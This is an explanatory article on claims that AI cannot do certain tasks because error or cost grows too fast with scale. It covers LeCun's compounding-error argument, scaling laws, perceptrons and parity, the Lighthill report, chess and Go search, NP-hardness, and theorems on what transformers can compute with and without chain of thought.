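# Claims that AI cannot do a task because error or cost grows too fast with scale, and how they have fared

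## What a scaling-limit argument claims

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, write an answer in small pieces, one after another. Critics argue that a model that gets 1% of the pieces wrong therefore cannot write a long correct answer. They assume that a single wrong piece spoils the answer, so the chance of a faultless answer is 99% for one piece, about 37% for a hundred pieces and about 0.004% for a thousand.

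The best-known advocate of this view is Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner and former longtime chief AI scientist at Meta. In his 2024 Harvard lecture, *Objective-Driven AI*, he gave the chance that a model writing an answer in n pieces gets it right as (1 − e)ⁿ, where e is the chance of a mistake in each piece. The chance of a correct answer therefore falls as the answer gets longer, a problem he called "not fixable (without a major redesign)". He still called such models "doomed" at a New York University seminar in September 2025, according to the trade site PPC Land.

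Plenty of other claims about what AI will never do have the same shape, though they concern quite different things. A scaling-limit argument is an argument that a capability is out of reach because error or cost grows too fast as the task or the system gets larger. In general form:

1. Doing the task at size n takes a certain amount of some resource, or a certain degree of accuracy. Call it R(n).
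2. R(n) grows very fast as n grows.
3. The supply is bounded: nobody can provide more than some amount B.
4. So beyond some size n, where R(n) passes B, no system can do the task.

"Size" can be the length of an answer, the number of stops on a delivery route, or the quality someone wants from a model. In LeCun's case, R(n) is the accuracy a model needs on each piece of an answer n pieces long, and B is the best accuracy that models can reach. To have an even chance of getting a thousand-piece answer entirely right, a model can have an error rate of at most about 0.07% per piece.

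Any steady growth eventually exceeds a fixed limit, but the speed of growth determines how much larger a task comes within reach when the limit is raised. If R(n) is proportional to n, doubling the limit doubles the size of task within reach, but if R(n) doubles with every unit added to n, doubling the limit adds only one unit.

### Tokens, parameters, loss and compute

A language model writes in tokens, which are whole words or parts of words. As LeCun explains in the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Yann Lecun*, the model gives a probability to every token in its dictionary, picks one according to those probabilities, adds it to the text so far, and starts again. A model that works this way is called autoregressive.

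A very large mathematical function turns the text so far into probabilities. The adjustable numbers inside it are called parameters, or weights. According to LeCun's Harvard slides, a model typically has between one billion and 500 billion of them. Training sets these numbers. An algorithm shows the model examples, compares its output with what it should have produced, and adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce the error.

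Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict the next token of a very large body of text. It takes weeks or months and uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). Later stages adapt the pretrained model, for instance by rewarding it for good answers. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, treats pretraining as the source of the intelligence that the other methods harness.

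The usual yardstick for pretraining is the loss, or log-perplexity. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains it with the sentence "I really like chocolate". Give the model the first three words and look up the probability it assigned to "chocolate". Do the same for every token in a text, take the negative natural logarithm of each probability, and average. The text has to be one that the model did not see in training, or memory would pass for skill. Lower is better, and a model that gave every correct token a probability of 100% would have a loss of zero. A loss of 6 corresponds to a typical probability of about 0.25% for the correct token, a loss of 3 to about 5%. (Typical here means the geometric average.)

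Compute is the number of arithmetic operations spent on training a model or running it. People also use the word loosely for the chips that do the arithmetic. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) gives an approximate rule for training compute of six operations per parameter for each token of training text. A model of 1.5 billion parameters, the largest in the paper's main experiments, would need about 2 × 10²⁰ operations to go once through 23 billion tokens. Estimates for OpenAI's GPT-4, released in 2023, are about a hundred thousand times that.

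### The four quantities

The oldest worry is about the number of computing steps. Some tasks seem to require trying every possibility, and the number of possibilities can double with each item added. Someone choosing which of n items to pack has 2ⁿ combinations, which is about a billion for 30 items and about 10³⁰ for 100. A machine that checked a billion billion combinations a second would need about 40,000 years for 100 items, and a machine twice as fast could handle only 101 items in the same time. These arguments usually come from mathematics, and the strongest are proofs.

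LeCun's formula is about accumulated error. Each step may take little computation, but a long task has many chances to go wrong, and one mistake may ruin everything after it. The steps can be tokens, the lines of a proof, or the actions of an AI agent, a system that carries out a job by itself over minutes or hours.

A different family of arguments concerns the training resources needed to lower loss. Here n is the quality of the model, and R(n) is the compute, data or number of parameters needed to reach it. The philosopher Toby Ord said in an interview with 80,000 Hours that each halving of the remaining error takes a million times as much compute, so after a couple more halvings "probably it's game over".

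Other scaling-limit arguments concern the supply of money, data and electricity. Bengio and colleagues put the cost of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of dollars, and they name data and energy as bottlenecks that could slow progress before 2030. Ord's *The Scaling Paradox* (Forethought, 2025) reports that GPT-3 took about 70 times the compute of GPT-2, and GPT-4 about 70 times that of GPT-3. Arguments about money and electricity often depend on arguments about loss. They take the requirement, R(n), from a fitted curve and the bound, B, from the size of the power grid or a company's bank balance.

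### Exponential and power-law growth

"Grows very fast" can refer to an exponential or a power law, and writers on both sides confuse the two. In exponential growth or decay, adding a fixed amount to the input always multiplies the output by a fixed factor, as when each extra token multiplies the chance of a faultless answer by 0.99. In a power law, multiplying the input by a fixed factor always multiplies the output by a fixed factor. Kaplan and colleagues found that loss falls roughly as compute to the power −0.05, so each doubling of compute multiplies the loss by about 0.966. Halving the loss therefore takes about 20 doublings, or about a million times the compute.

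| Number of steps, or multiple of the starting compute | Chance that every step is right, at 1% error per step (exponential) | Loss as a share of its starting value, exponent 0.05 (power law) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| 10 | 0.90 | 0.89 |
| 100 | 0.37 | 0.79 |
| 1,000 | 0.00004 | 0.71 |
| 10,000 | 2 × 10⁻⁴⁴ | 0.63 |
| 1,000,000 | about 10⁻⁴³⁶⁵ | 0.50 |

Both columns are bad news, because the chance of a faultless answer falls almost to zero while the loss, which people want to reduce, barely falls. How slowly the loss falls depends heavily on the exponent. For the number of parameters, Kaplan and colleagues found an exponent of 0.076 instead of 0.05. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) calculates that halving the loss with that exponent takes about ten thousand times as many parameters, far below the factor of a million for an exponent of 0.05.

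On ordinary axes, exponential growth and a steep power law are hard to tell apart without labels, because both curves stay near the bottom of the plot and then shoot up. If the compute needed for a task doubles with every unit of task size, it grows about a millionfold between size 0 and size 20, but at size 10 it has reached only a thousandth of its final value. The power law behaves similarly if accuracy is measured as Ord does, by dividing one by the loss. With an exponent of 0.05, the compute needed grows as the twentieth power of accuracy. Going from accuracy 1 to accuracy 2 therefore also takes about a million times as much compute, and at 1.5 the curve has reached only about a third of one percent of its final height.

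Beyond this point, if compute doubles with each unit, every further 20 units multiply it by another million. Under the power law, going from accuracy 2 to 3 multiplies the compute by about 3,300, and going from 3 to 4 by about 315. Compute still rises at every step, but by a smaller factor each time. Computer scientists often call problems tractable if the compute they need grows as a power law, and intractable if it grows exponentially. Ord replies that the powers they have in mind are rarely higher than 3, and that few people would call a problem tractable if its compute grew as the twentieth power.

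Where the wall appears on a plot depends partly on how the plot is drawn. If the vertical axis covers only a thousandth of its original range, the steep part of the curve appears further left, even though the task hasn't changed. The bound on supply, a horizontal line across the plot at B, sets the real limit, so an argument that doesn't specify B has not yet located a limit.

Researchers mostly use logarithmic axes, on which equal distances represent equal multiples, such as 1, 10, 100 and 1,000. If both axes are logarithmic, a power law becomes a straight line whose slope is the exponent. If only the output axis is logarithmic, an exponential becomes a straight line. Charts on which only the compute axis is logarithmic are easy to misread. OpenAI published one in 2024 for its model o1, showing accuracy on competition mathematics rising in a fairly straight line. Ord points out that a straight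 line on such a chart means each further gain of the same size multiplies the compute required by a fixed factor, so compute grows exponentially with accuracy.

A straight line on logarithmic axes shows that the same rule has held across the range of the data. How much improvement the rule gives for a given increase in scale depends on the slope and on the numbers along the axes, which are easy to skip. In Kaplan and colleagues' compute chart, the line runs steadily from one corner to the other, but Ord notes that the loss only halves, from 6 to 3, while compute rises by a factor of a million, from 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻¹ in their units.

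Text is never perfectly predictable, so many fitted curves include an irreducible loss, a floor that no amount of size or data would remove. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives the standard form as L(C) = L∞ + A·C^(−α), where C is compute, data or model size, L∞ is the floor, A is a constant and α is the exponent. Only the loss above the floor follows a straight line. Anyone who forgets to subtract the floor will see the line bend, and may conclude that progress is running out. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) reports that leaving out the floor can also make the exponent look less than half its true size.

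### When such a claim fails, holds, or covers one method only

A scaling-limit claim can't be tested until it specifies the task, its size, the method, how much of the resource the method can use, and how often the system has to succeed. For example, "AI will never write long correct proofs" leaves all of these open.

The clearest way to refute a scaling-limit claim is to show that a system of the kind it covers can reliably do the task beyond the stated size and within the stated budget. One faultless answer of a thousand tokens would not be enough, because if each token independently has a 1% chance of being wrong, about one answer in 23,000 of that length will still be faultless.

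An argument can also have correct arithmetic but a false premise. Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, writes that the algebra in LeCun's formula is correct, but that it is an open question whether real systems meet its assumptions, one of which is that mistakes are never repaired. If real systems don't meet them, the argument doesn't describe those systems accurately. Its conclusion might still be true for another reason, such as a lack of training data for the task.

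A claim holds only if its premises are true over the whole range it covers. A proof can establish this for every possible method, under the conditions stated in the theorem. Measurements provide weaker support. *From Approximation to Emergence* treats a fitted scaling law as a local empirical model because different experiments give different slopes. A limit based on such a law is therefore supported only within the range of the data, and is a forecast beyond it. The fact that nobody has yet done a task is even weaker evidence.

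Many claims fall in between, because they are true of one method but don't cover others. Trying every combination takes 2ⁿ steps, but another method may not need to try them all. LeCun's claim is limited in this way, since it concerns autoregressive models and the words "without a major redesign" allow for other designs. It is hard to decide what counts as another design. Miranda considers an autoregressive model paired with a verifier, a program that checks each step and sends the model back when the step is invalid. If that pair writes long correct proofs, a critic can say that the limit was real and the verifier got around it, while a defender of the models can say that autoregressive models never had that limit. They could settle which of them is right only if the claim had named its method beforehand.

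A claim that a model is unaffordable should include a date as well as a price, because budgets can grow. Ord cites estimates that training compute was growing about fourfold a year. At that rate, the million-fold increase that looks absurd as a single purchase takes ten years, provided someone keeps paying for it.

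## Proofs that the cost of a task explodes with its size

New data can't overturn a proof, but a proof applies only to the machine and the problem defined in it. Several times, people have got a machine to do a supposedly impossible task by changing the machine or the problem.

### Perceptrons and parity

In 1969 Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert of MIT published *Perceptrons*, a mathematical study of the simplest kind of neural network. A perceptron checks its input for features, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the results, and outputs yes if the total exceeds a threshold. It can learn the weights from examples.

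One task in the book is parity, which means deciding whether an odd number of n lights are on. Suppose a perceptron takes two lights as separate inputs, with weights a and b, and outputs yes when the weights of the lit ones add up to more than a threshold t. It must output no when both lights are off, so t can't be below zero. It must output yes when exactly one is on, so a and b must each exceed t. But then a + b also exceeds t, so no choice of weights can prevent the perceptron from wrongly outputting yes when both are on.

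A perceptron can get around this by using features that depend on several lights at once, but Minsky and Papert proved that at least one feature must depend on all n lights. If every feature has the form "all the lights in this group are on", the perceptron needs one for every possible group, or 2ⁿ − 1 in total, which is three features for two lights and about a billion for 30.

Adding a second layer greatly reduces the count. For n lights, the network has n "hidden" units between the lights and the output, each a small perceptron. Unit 1 switches on if at least one light is on, unit 2 if at least two are, and so on. The output unit adds unit 1, subtracts unit 2, adds unit 3, and keeps alternating. If three of five lights are on, units 1, 2 and 3 are on and the sum is 1 − 1 + 1 = 1, so the number of lights on is odd. If four are on, the sum is 0, so the number is even. For 30 lights, this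 takes 30 hidden units and 930 connections, while the single-layer machine needed a billion features.

Minsky and Papert knew that networks with more layers could do more, but their intuitive judgment was that extending perceptrons this way would be sterile, and they invited others to confirm or reject it. In 1986 David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams popularised backpropagation, a method for calculating how much each weight in every layer contributed to an error, and used it to train small networks on parity, among other problems. The theorem about single-layer perceptrons still holds, but the unproved guess about deeper networks was wrong.

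### The Lighthill report and the combinatorial explosion

A much broader argument followed in Britain. The Science Research Council, which funded university research, asked the Cambridge mathematician James Lighthill for an outsider's view of AI, and he spent two months reading and talking to researchers. The *Lighthill Report* (1973) describes widespread disappointment among people in the field and singles out one general cause, the "combinatorial explosion". As a program stores more facts, the number of ways to combine them grows explosively.

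Lighthill saw the explosion nearly everywhere. He thought programs that learned to recognise words from more and more speakers were feasible only for tiny vocabularies, such as the ten digits. In theorem proving, he wrote, the explosion rapidly cancelled out any advantage from faster computers. He admired Terry Winograd's program that discussed coloured blocks on a simulated table in English, but it needed a large computer to hold even that conversation at a slow pace, and he expected the explosion to obstruct any extension to a much wider subject. He also reported that people who had studied the work generally thought broad systems able to learn from a large store of knowledge were unrealistic for the twentieth century, and he declined to speculate beyond it. According to the historical overview accompanying the report, the British academic establishment lost confidence in AI for almost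 a decade.

This was a fairly accurate forecast for the rest of the century, but it is less convincing now as an explanation. Programs can transcribe ordinary speech, translate, prove theorems and discuss almost any subject, even though the number of possible combinations is as large as ever.

Lighthill himself noted that successful programs avoided the combinatorial explosion by relying on heuristics, by which he meant stored knowledge from human experience of the problem. He counted this against the field because people had to supply the knowledge. Whether machines could learn it themselves was a separate question, and his evidence on it was mainly the poor record of the learning programs of his day.

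### Chess and Go

Chess was one of Lighthill's test cases. He wrote that after 25 years of work, the best programs played like experienced county club players, and masters beat them easily. The programs' skill came from a scoring formula that people had written, and researchers did not think learning programs could be applied to chess.

The most famous number in these arguments also comes from chess. In 1950 Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, estimated how many games a program would have to consider to play perfectly. A typical position offers about 30 legal moves, so a move by each side multiplies the possibilities by roughly a thousand. After 40 moves by each side, there are 1,000⁴⁰, or 10¹²⁰, possible games. A machine that played out a billion of them every second would need more than 10¹⁰³ years to finish.

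Shannon used the number to dismiss only one method of playing chess by machine, and he then described another: look a few moves ahead, score the resulting positions, and pick the move that leads to the best score if the opponent also plays well. Later programmers added a rule for skipping any line of play that is already worse than one the program has found. If the program happens to try the best moves first, the rule cuts the work to roughly its square root. Looking eight single moves ahead then means examining fewer than two million positions instead of about 660 billion. IBM's Deep Blue used this kind of search, examining around 200 million positions a second, when it beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997.

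Go is larger than chess, with about 250 moves per position and 150 moves per game, which gives around 10³⁶⁰ possible sequences. Nobody had written a good formula for scoring Go positions, but Google DeepMind's AlphaGo learned one. It used one neural network to propose a few promising moves and another to estimate who was winning. DeepMind trained them on games played by people and by the program itself. In 2016 AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, by four games to one. According to DeepMind, in an earlier match it had examined thousands of times fewer positions than Deep Blue did against Kasparov. A later program, AlphaZero, learned both chess and Go purely by playing against itself.

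No chess program can tell whether White has a forced win from the opening position. Shannon's number, an estimate of how many chess games are possible, is too large for a program to find out by searching every game, but a program can beat people without knowing the answer. The technologist Nathan Myhrvold once argued that some mathematical problems are so complicated that they will always challenge computers, and that people who can make progress on them need not fear for their work. In the same passage, he named chess and Go as AI's most impressive achievements. Gwern points out in *Complexity no Bar to AI* that those games are computationally hard in the same way as the mathematical problems Myhrvold thought would protect people's work.

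### NP-hardness and worst cases

Counting possibilities shows only that one method is slow. Computer scientists have a stronger tool, which covers all methods at once.

A yes-or-no problem belongs to the class NP if there is a fast way to check a proposed solution, where "fast" means that the number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. One example is whether some route through a given set of cities is shorter than 1,000 kilometres, since anyone given a route can add up its length. A problem is NP-hard if a fast method for it would yield a fast method for every problem in NP. Finding the shortest route, known as the travelling salesman problem, is NP-hard, and so are thousands of other problems in scheduling, packing and circuit design. Most computer scientists believe that no fast method exists for any of them. This conjecture, P ≠ NP, is unproven, so an NP-hardness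 proof alone doesn't rule out a fast method.

NP-hardness is worst-case hardness, meaning that every method is slow on at least some inputs. It implies nothing about typical inputs. Twenty cities have about 6 × 10¹⁶ possible routes, too many for an ordinary computer to check one by one. Yet in 2006 the mathematician William Cook and his colleagues found a provably shortest route through 85,900 points on a microchip. This took about 136 years of processor time, spread over many machines, which is a lot of computation but far less than 2^85,900 steps would take. Finding a nearly shortest route is easier still. Gwern cites a tour of 1,904,711 places around the world that, by 2007, was within 0.0474% of the best possible length.

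Avrim Blum and Ronald Rivest proved that training a neural network with just two hidden units and one output unit is NP-complete. *The Mathematics of AI Winters* (2026) reasonably takes the result to mean that even when good weights exist, there is no general reason to expect a training method to find them with a realistic amount of computation. But engineers now routinely train networks with hundreds of billions of parameters. They don't require weights that fit every example perfectly, and their data are much easier to fit than the examples in the proof. Similarly, theorems that every language model must hallucinate on some input don't show that it must hallucinate on most inputs, as the title of *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible* (2025) indicates.

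Gwern's essay lists ways around such proofs. Two of the more useful are accepting near-optimal answers and relying on good average performance. A program can also use randomness and accept a small chance of error, which repeated runs reduce. It can exploit special features of its inputs. Sorting a list by comparing items takes about n log n steps, but if the items are whole numbers in a limited range, a program can sort them in about n. People can also change the problem, for example by putting barcodes on a warehouse floor so that a robot that navigates badly can find its way.

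Gwern was answering the writer Ramez Naam, who argued that complexity makes runaway growth of machine intelligence unlikely. Naam reasoned that if the difficulty of designing a mind grows as the square of its intelligence, an AI twice as intelligent as the team that built it could design a successor only 70% as intelligent as itself. Gwern replied that the AI could copy itself to get a successor 100% as intelligent, and that Naam had no good reason to assume a fixed supply of computing power. Small gains in ability can also bring large rewards. In 2016, the chess program Komodo's rating implied that it would score about 94% per game against Magnus Carlsen at his peak, which would give it a 99.8% chance of winning a five-game match.

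These ways around a hardness proof do not always work. Cryptography depends on problems that are hard for nearly every key, since a code that protected only a few messages would be useless. Approximation can also be NP-hard. If the "distances" between cities can be any numbers, no fast method can guarantee a route within a fixed multiple of the shortest, unless P = NP. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion of Gwern's essay *Complexity no bar to AI* takes the sensible middle position that complexity is still a decent guide to difficulty, especially the average-case complexity of finding an approximate answer.

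### A proof that learning to behave like a human is intractable

In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024) set out to prove that nobody can build a human-like mind by machine learning with a feasible amount of computation. They imagine an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who has perfect data about what people do and can use any learning method, including those that nobody has invented yet.

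The formal problem, AI-by-Learning, goes as follows. A situation s is a string of n zeros and ones, and a behaviour is another such string. For each situation, some set B_s of behaviours, out of the set B of all possible ones, counts as human-like. Dr. Ingenia draws examples of situations and behaviours from a distribution D, and must find a program A, no longer than some limit K, for which

Pr[A(s) ∈ B_s] ≥ |B_s|/|B| + ε(n).

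A has to pick a human-like behaviour more often than random guessing would, by a margin ε(n), and Dr. Ingenia only has to succeed with some probability δ(n). Both can be very small, as long as they stay above 1/nᵈ for some fixed d. Van Rooij and colleagues reason that if even this task takes too much computation, the real one must be harder.

The proof connects AI-by-Learning to an artificial problem called Perfect-vs-Chance. Someone receives examples, each a string of n bits with a one-bit label, and a promise that one of two things is true: either a short, efficient program predicts the labels perfectly, or no short program does noticeably better than a coin. The task is to tell which. Van Rooij and colleagues take from a 2022 paper by Shuichi Hirahara the result that this is intractable. The rest is a proof by contradiction:

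1. Suppose that a fast method M solves AI-by-Learning.
2. Take any case of Perfect-vs-Chance, and give its examples to M as though the strings were situations and the labels were human behaviour.
3. M returns a program. Test it on fresh examples. Repeat the whole procedure a number of times and keep the best program.
4. If that program clearly beats chance, answer "perfect". Otherwise answer "chance".
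5. This procedure is fast and very probably right, which contradicts Hirahara's result. So M can't exist.

Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that any system built in the next few decades is astronomically unlikely to be anything like a human mind. They consider existing systems "decoys" that seem human-like only because people test them too gently.

Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, locates the error in step 2 above. At the start of the argument, D is the distribution of human behaviour, and M has to learn only that. In step 2, M receives examples from whatever distribution the Perfect-vs-Chance problem supplies, which can be anything that a fast program can generate. The argument's assumptions don't guarantee that M can learn from those examples. Human behaviour is highly structured (chess players follow the rules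 of chess, for instance), and a method might exploit that structure and fail on everything else. If M has to work for every distribution, the proof is valid, but it shows only that some functions are easy to compute and infeasible to learn from examples, which computer scientists have known since the 1980s.

Guerzhoy argues that the proof must contain an error by replacing human behaviour in it with the labels in ImageNet, a well-known collection of photographs. The mathematics doesn't change, so the proof would imply that learning to label those photographs is intractable, yet neural networks have done this well since 2012. It would even rule out learning to tell dark pictures from bright ones. He also draws a comparison with SAT, the problem of finding true-or-false values that satisfy a list of logical conditions. SAT is NP-complete, but it is easy when each condition involves only two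 variables, so a proof that a general problem is hard doesn't show that a particular case of it is hard.

One possible repair to the proof starts from a premise that van Rooij and colleagues mention, that people with pen and paper can in principle carry out any computation. If so, human behaviour includes some functions that are very hard to learn from examples, such as the scrambling functions of cryptography. Guerzhoy doubts that this saves the proof. People do such calculations by writing down intermediate steps, and learning may be easy if the data include those steps. If the data include a program for the calculation, the learner has little left to work out. If someone deliberately removes the information that a learner needs, its failure is unsurprising and has little bearing on building a mind.

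Guerzhoy's objection defeats the proof as published, though he notes that he hasn't proved that learning human behaviour is tractable. Van Rooij and Guest still rely on the theorem in a 2026 article for psychologists. Radboud University's *De sociale psychologie onderzoekt zichzelf, en nu wél goed* summarises the article as a warning against treating AI models as a short cut in the study of cognition. The article restates the theorem's conclusion without changing the assumption about the data.

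### What a transformer can do in one pass

Other theorems concern transformers, the type of neural network behind nearly all large language models. A transformer passes text through a stack of layers. Within a layer, it can process all the tokens of a prompt in parallel, but the layers have to run one after another. Each pass through the stack produces one token, so GPT-3, which has 96 layers, performs 96 consecutive stages of work per token, whatever the question.

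*The Parallelism Tradeoff* (William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal, 2023) shows that a transformer can solve only problems in a class called TC⁰ in a single pass, if it has a fixed number of layers and its internal numbers gain digits only slowly as the input gets longer. TC⁰ contains the problems that a circuit of threshold gates, which are essentially perceptrons, can solve with a fixed number of layers and a number of gates that grows as a power of the input length. Parity is in this class because such a circuit can compute it using hidden units.

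Keeping track of moving objects probably isn't. Put five balls, A to E, in a row and swap them around:

| Swap | Row afterwards |
|---|---|
| start | A B C D E |
| positions 1 and 2 | B A C D E |
| positions 2 and 3 | B C A D E |
| positions 1 and 5 | E C A D B |
| positions 3 and 4 | E C D A B |

Each row depends on the one before, and the order of the swaps matters. With at most four balls, a known shortcut gives the final row in a fixed number of layers, however many swaps there are. With five or more, a theorem that David Barrington proved in the 1980s implies that the problem is as hard as any in a class called NC¹. Most experts believe NC¹ is larger than TC⁰. If they are right, any given transformer has a number of swaps beyond which it can't reliably give the final row in one pass.

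The table also shows the remedy. A model that writes out the row after each swap never needs to do more than one swap per row, and one swap is easy. This is a chain of thought, intermediate reasoning that a model writes out before its answer. Every token it writes becomes part of the input to the next pass, so the text serves as a memory, and the number of consecutive stages grows with the length of the text. Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, proved how much this adds for an input of length n:

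| Tokens written before the answer | What a transformer with suitable weights can solve |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC⁰ |
| About log n | At most slightly more |
| About n | Also any task that needs only a fixed amount of memory, such as tracking five balls |
| Up to a power of n | Exactly the problems that an ordinary computer can solve in a number of steps that grows as a power of n |

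Zhiyuan Li and colleagues reached a similar result in 2024 and trained small transformers on such tasks. Writing out the steps greatly improved accuracy, especially in models with few layers.

Answering the five-ball problem immediately takes five letters, while writing out every row for a thousand swaps takes 5,000. Each letter needs its own pass through the model, and every later pass has more text to process. The number of tokens grows in proportion to the number of swaps, which is manageable. But writing out the steps doesn't make an NP-hard problem easy, because if the number of steps grows exponentially, so does the text.

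More layers would also help, and few are needed. A network can combine the swaps in pairs, then combine the pairs, and so on, instead of following the swaps one at a time. This takes about ten rounds for a thousand swaps and 20 for a million. Merrill and Sabharwal proved in a later paper that a transformer can do this if its number of layers grows with the logarithm of the input length. If each round took four layers, a 96-layer model could do 24 rounds, enough for about 16 million swaps. So the one-pass limit is real, but for this task it could lie far beyond any prompt that people write. All these theorems concern what a transformer could do with some setting of its weights. Only experiments can show whether training finds that setting, and the evidence from multiplication and puzzles is less encouraging.

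### Whether one pass limits an agent

*Hallucination Stations* (Sikka and Sikka, 2025) argues that if a task needs more steps than a transformer performs, the transformer can get it right only by accident. To process N tokens, each represented by d numbers, a transformer performs about N²·d operations, whatever the question is. The paper's theorem states that if a prompt of length N contains a task of complexity n³ or higher, with n smaller than N, then a language model "or an LLM-based agent" will unavoidably hallucinate. The proof cites a 1965 theorem by Juris Hartmanis and Richard Stearns showing that more computing time makes some additional problems solvable.

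The first half of the premise, that a fixed number of operations can't solve a problem that needs more, is correct. But the 1965 theorem proves only that such problems exist, not that any of the everyday tasks in the paper is one of them.

Matrix multiplication, one of their examples, shows the problem with this argument. The schoolbook method for multiplying two square tables of n rows and n columns takes about n³ multiplications. (Faster methods have existed since 1969, so the task itself doesn't require n³.) The prompt has to contain both tables, so its length N is at least 2n² tokens. For n = 100, N is at least 20,000 and N² alone is at least 400 million, while the schoolbook method takes only a million multiplications. By their own formula, a single pass has more than enough operations for the task, though it may well get the answer wrong for some other reason.

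The formula also underestimates the work a model does on short prompts. Sikka and Sikka measured a small model, Llama-3.2-3B, which performed 109,243,372,873 operations on every 17-token prompt. That model represents each token by 3,072 numbers, so N²·d comes to less than 900,000, too low by a factor of more than 100,000. For short prompts, nearly all the work is multiplying by the model's weights, which takes about 6.4 billion operations per token, or two for each of the model's 3.2 billion parameters.

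More importantly, the bound covers only one pass through the model, and a model makes a new pass for every token it writes, so its total work grows with the task. Another of the paper's examples is listing every string of k symbols from a set of n. With n = 2 and k = 10, the list has 1,024 strings and about 10,000 symbols, and the model makes many passes to write it. The number of strings is n^k, which can be calculated without listing them, though the paper claims that a model can't give this number either.

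Sikka and Sikka give two reasons to doubt that models do better by reasoning at length before answering. The first is that each pass through the model is still just as limited, and a single reasoning step may need more computation than a pass can do. Merrill and Sabharwal's theorem rules out this objection for every problem solvable in a number of steps that grows as a power of its size, because the model can divide a large step into smaller ones. The second is that people allow far too few reasoning tokens for many tasks. This is correct for tasks that need exponentially many steps, but the limit then comes from the number of tokens allowed rather than the architecture.

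The weakest part of Sikka and Sikka's argument is the claim that one agent can't check another's work because checking is often harder than doing. Their example is verifying that a route through 20 cities is the shortest, which means comparing about 10¹⁷ routes if the checker can't use bounds or heuristics. Without that restriction, a method from 1962 finds the shortest route in about 400 million steps, which takes a laptop a few seconds. An agent that can write and run programs needs only a few dozen lines of code to do this, so the number of operations inside the model doesn't limit the calculation. Sikka and Sikka accept that several models working together can do more than one, and they suggest composite systems as a way to reduce the problem. Many agents are already composite systems in this sense, so the theorem doesn't apply to them.

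## The argument that small errors compound over long outputs

Yann LeCun presented his argument about long answers in March 2023, at a New York University debate on whether language models need sensory experience to understand anything. His slide shows all possible texts as a tree that branches at every token, with the correct answers as a smaller tree inside it. At each token, the model has a probability e of leaving the smaller tree. His formula gives the probability that an answer of n tokens is correct as (1 − e)ⁿ, which assumes that the model can never return to the smaller tree after leaving it.

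In posts after the debate, LeCun accepted that training can lower e, and that reinforcement learning from people's ratings may lower it further. But he maintained that neither removes the problem, because the model still writes one token after another. *自己回帰モデルのLLMは必ず誤る* ("Autoregressive LLMs always make mistakes"), a Japanese notes page, reproduces the posts.

The formula also holds only if errors are independent, meaning that a mistake at one token doesn't change the chance of a mistake at another. LeCun's MIT slides from July 2023 don't mention this condition. On the Lex Fridman Podcast in March 2024, he called it "a very strong assumption". By September 2025 he had included it in his slides, and *SSL, JEPA, World Models and the Future of AI* (LeCun, 2025) gives the formula "assuming independence of errors".

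### From accuracy to length

Even if every assumption holds, the formula is less gloomy than it looks. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, solve it for length. If p is the chance of getting one step right, the chance of getting H steps right is p multiplied by itself H times. Set that equal to the success rate s that someone wants, take logarithms, and

H = ln(s) / ln(p).

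| Accuracy per step | Steps at 50% success | Steps at 90% success | Steps at 99% success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 69 | 10 | 1 |
| 99.9% | 693 | 105 | 10 |
| 99.99% | 6,931 | 1,054 | 100 |

Raising per-step accuracy from 90% to 99% adds about 62 steps to the length of task a model can complete half the time, while raising it from 99.9% to 99.99% adds more than 6,200. The second gain is only 0.09 percentage points, so it would barely show on a benchmark made of single steps.

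Sinha and colleagues also calculate how accurate a model must be at each step to keep doubling the length of task it can complete. To have a 50% chance of completing 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 steps without an error, it needs a per-step accuracy of about 50%, 71%, 84%, 92% and 96%. Each doubling requires a smaller gain in accuracy than the last. But at any given accuracy, a task the model must complete 99% of the time can be only about one sixty-ninth as long as one it must complete 50% of the time.

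The formula sets a fixed limit only if e can't fall below some known value, and LeCun's slides don't give one. Miranda (2026), in *Why Energy-Based Models?*, suggests that the leading labs have lowered e, with more and better data, more compute and heavier later training, until the usable length exceeded what users need. Miranda puts the usable length at roughly 1/e tokens, where the formula gives a 37% chance of success. The evidence is circumstantial. In 2022 a person had to watch over nearly every step a model took, and by 2026 long runs of steps were routine. The formula doesn't show how much it costs to halve e.

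### Dropping the assumptions one at a time

People who apply the formula usually make four assumptions: the error rate is the same at every token, errors are independent, the model never recovers, and only one sequence of tokens is acceptable. For each assumption, the table gives an example of what happens without it. Every row except the one with a falling error rate starts from an average error rate of 1% per token.

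| Change | Shape of the curve | Success at 1,000 tokens | Success at 1,000,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Exponential decay | 0.004% | Practically zero |
| The error rate is 10% at the first token, 5% at the second, and 10%/t at token t | Power law | 47% | 24% |
| A tenth of answers have a 10% error rate and the others have none | Falls to 90%, then flat | 90% | 90% |
| A model that has gone wrong has a 20% chance of recovering at each token | Falls to 95%, then flat | 95% | 95% |
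| Nine out of ten departures from the expected text are harmless | Exponential decay, ten times slower | 37% | Practically zero |

The error rate might fall over the course of a text because later tokens have more context. It can also rise, and then the chance of success drops even faster than LeCun's formula predicts.

Predicting how many long answers will be faultless requires knowing how errors cluster as well as their average rate. With an average of 1% per token and answers of a hundred tokens, 37% of answers are faultless if errors are independent. If all the errors fall in the same 1% of answers, 99% are faultless, and if every answer contains exactly one error, none are. Some clustering seems likely, since a model that misreads a question will get much of the answer wrong, while one that understands it may get everything right.

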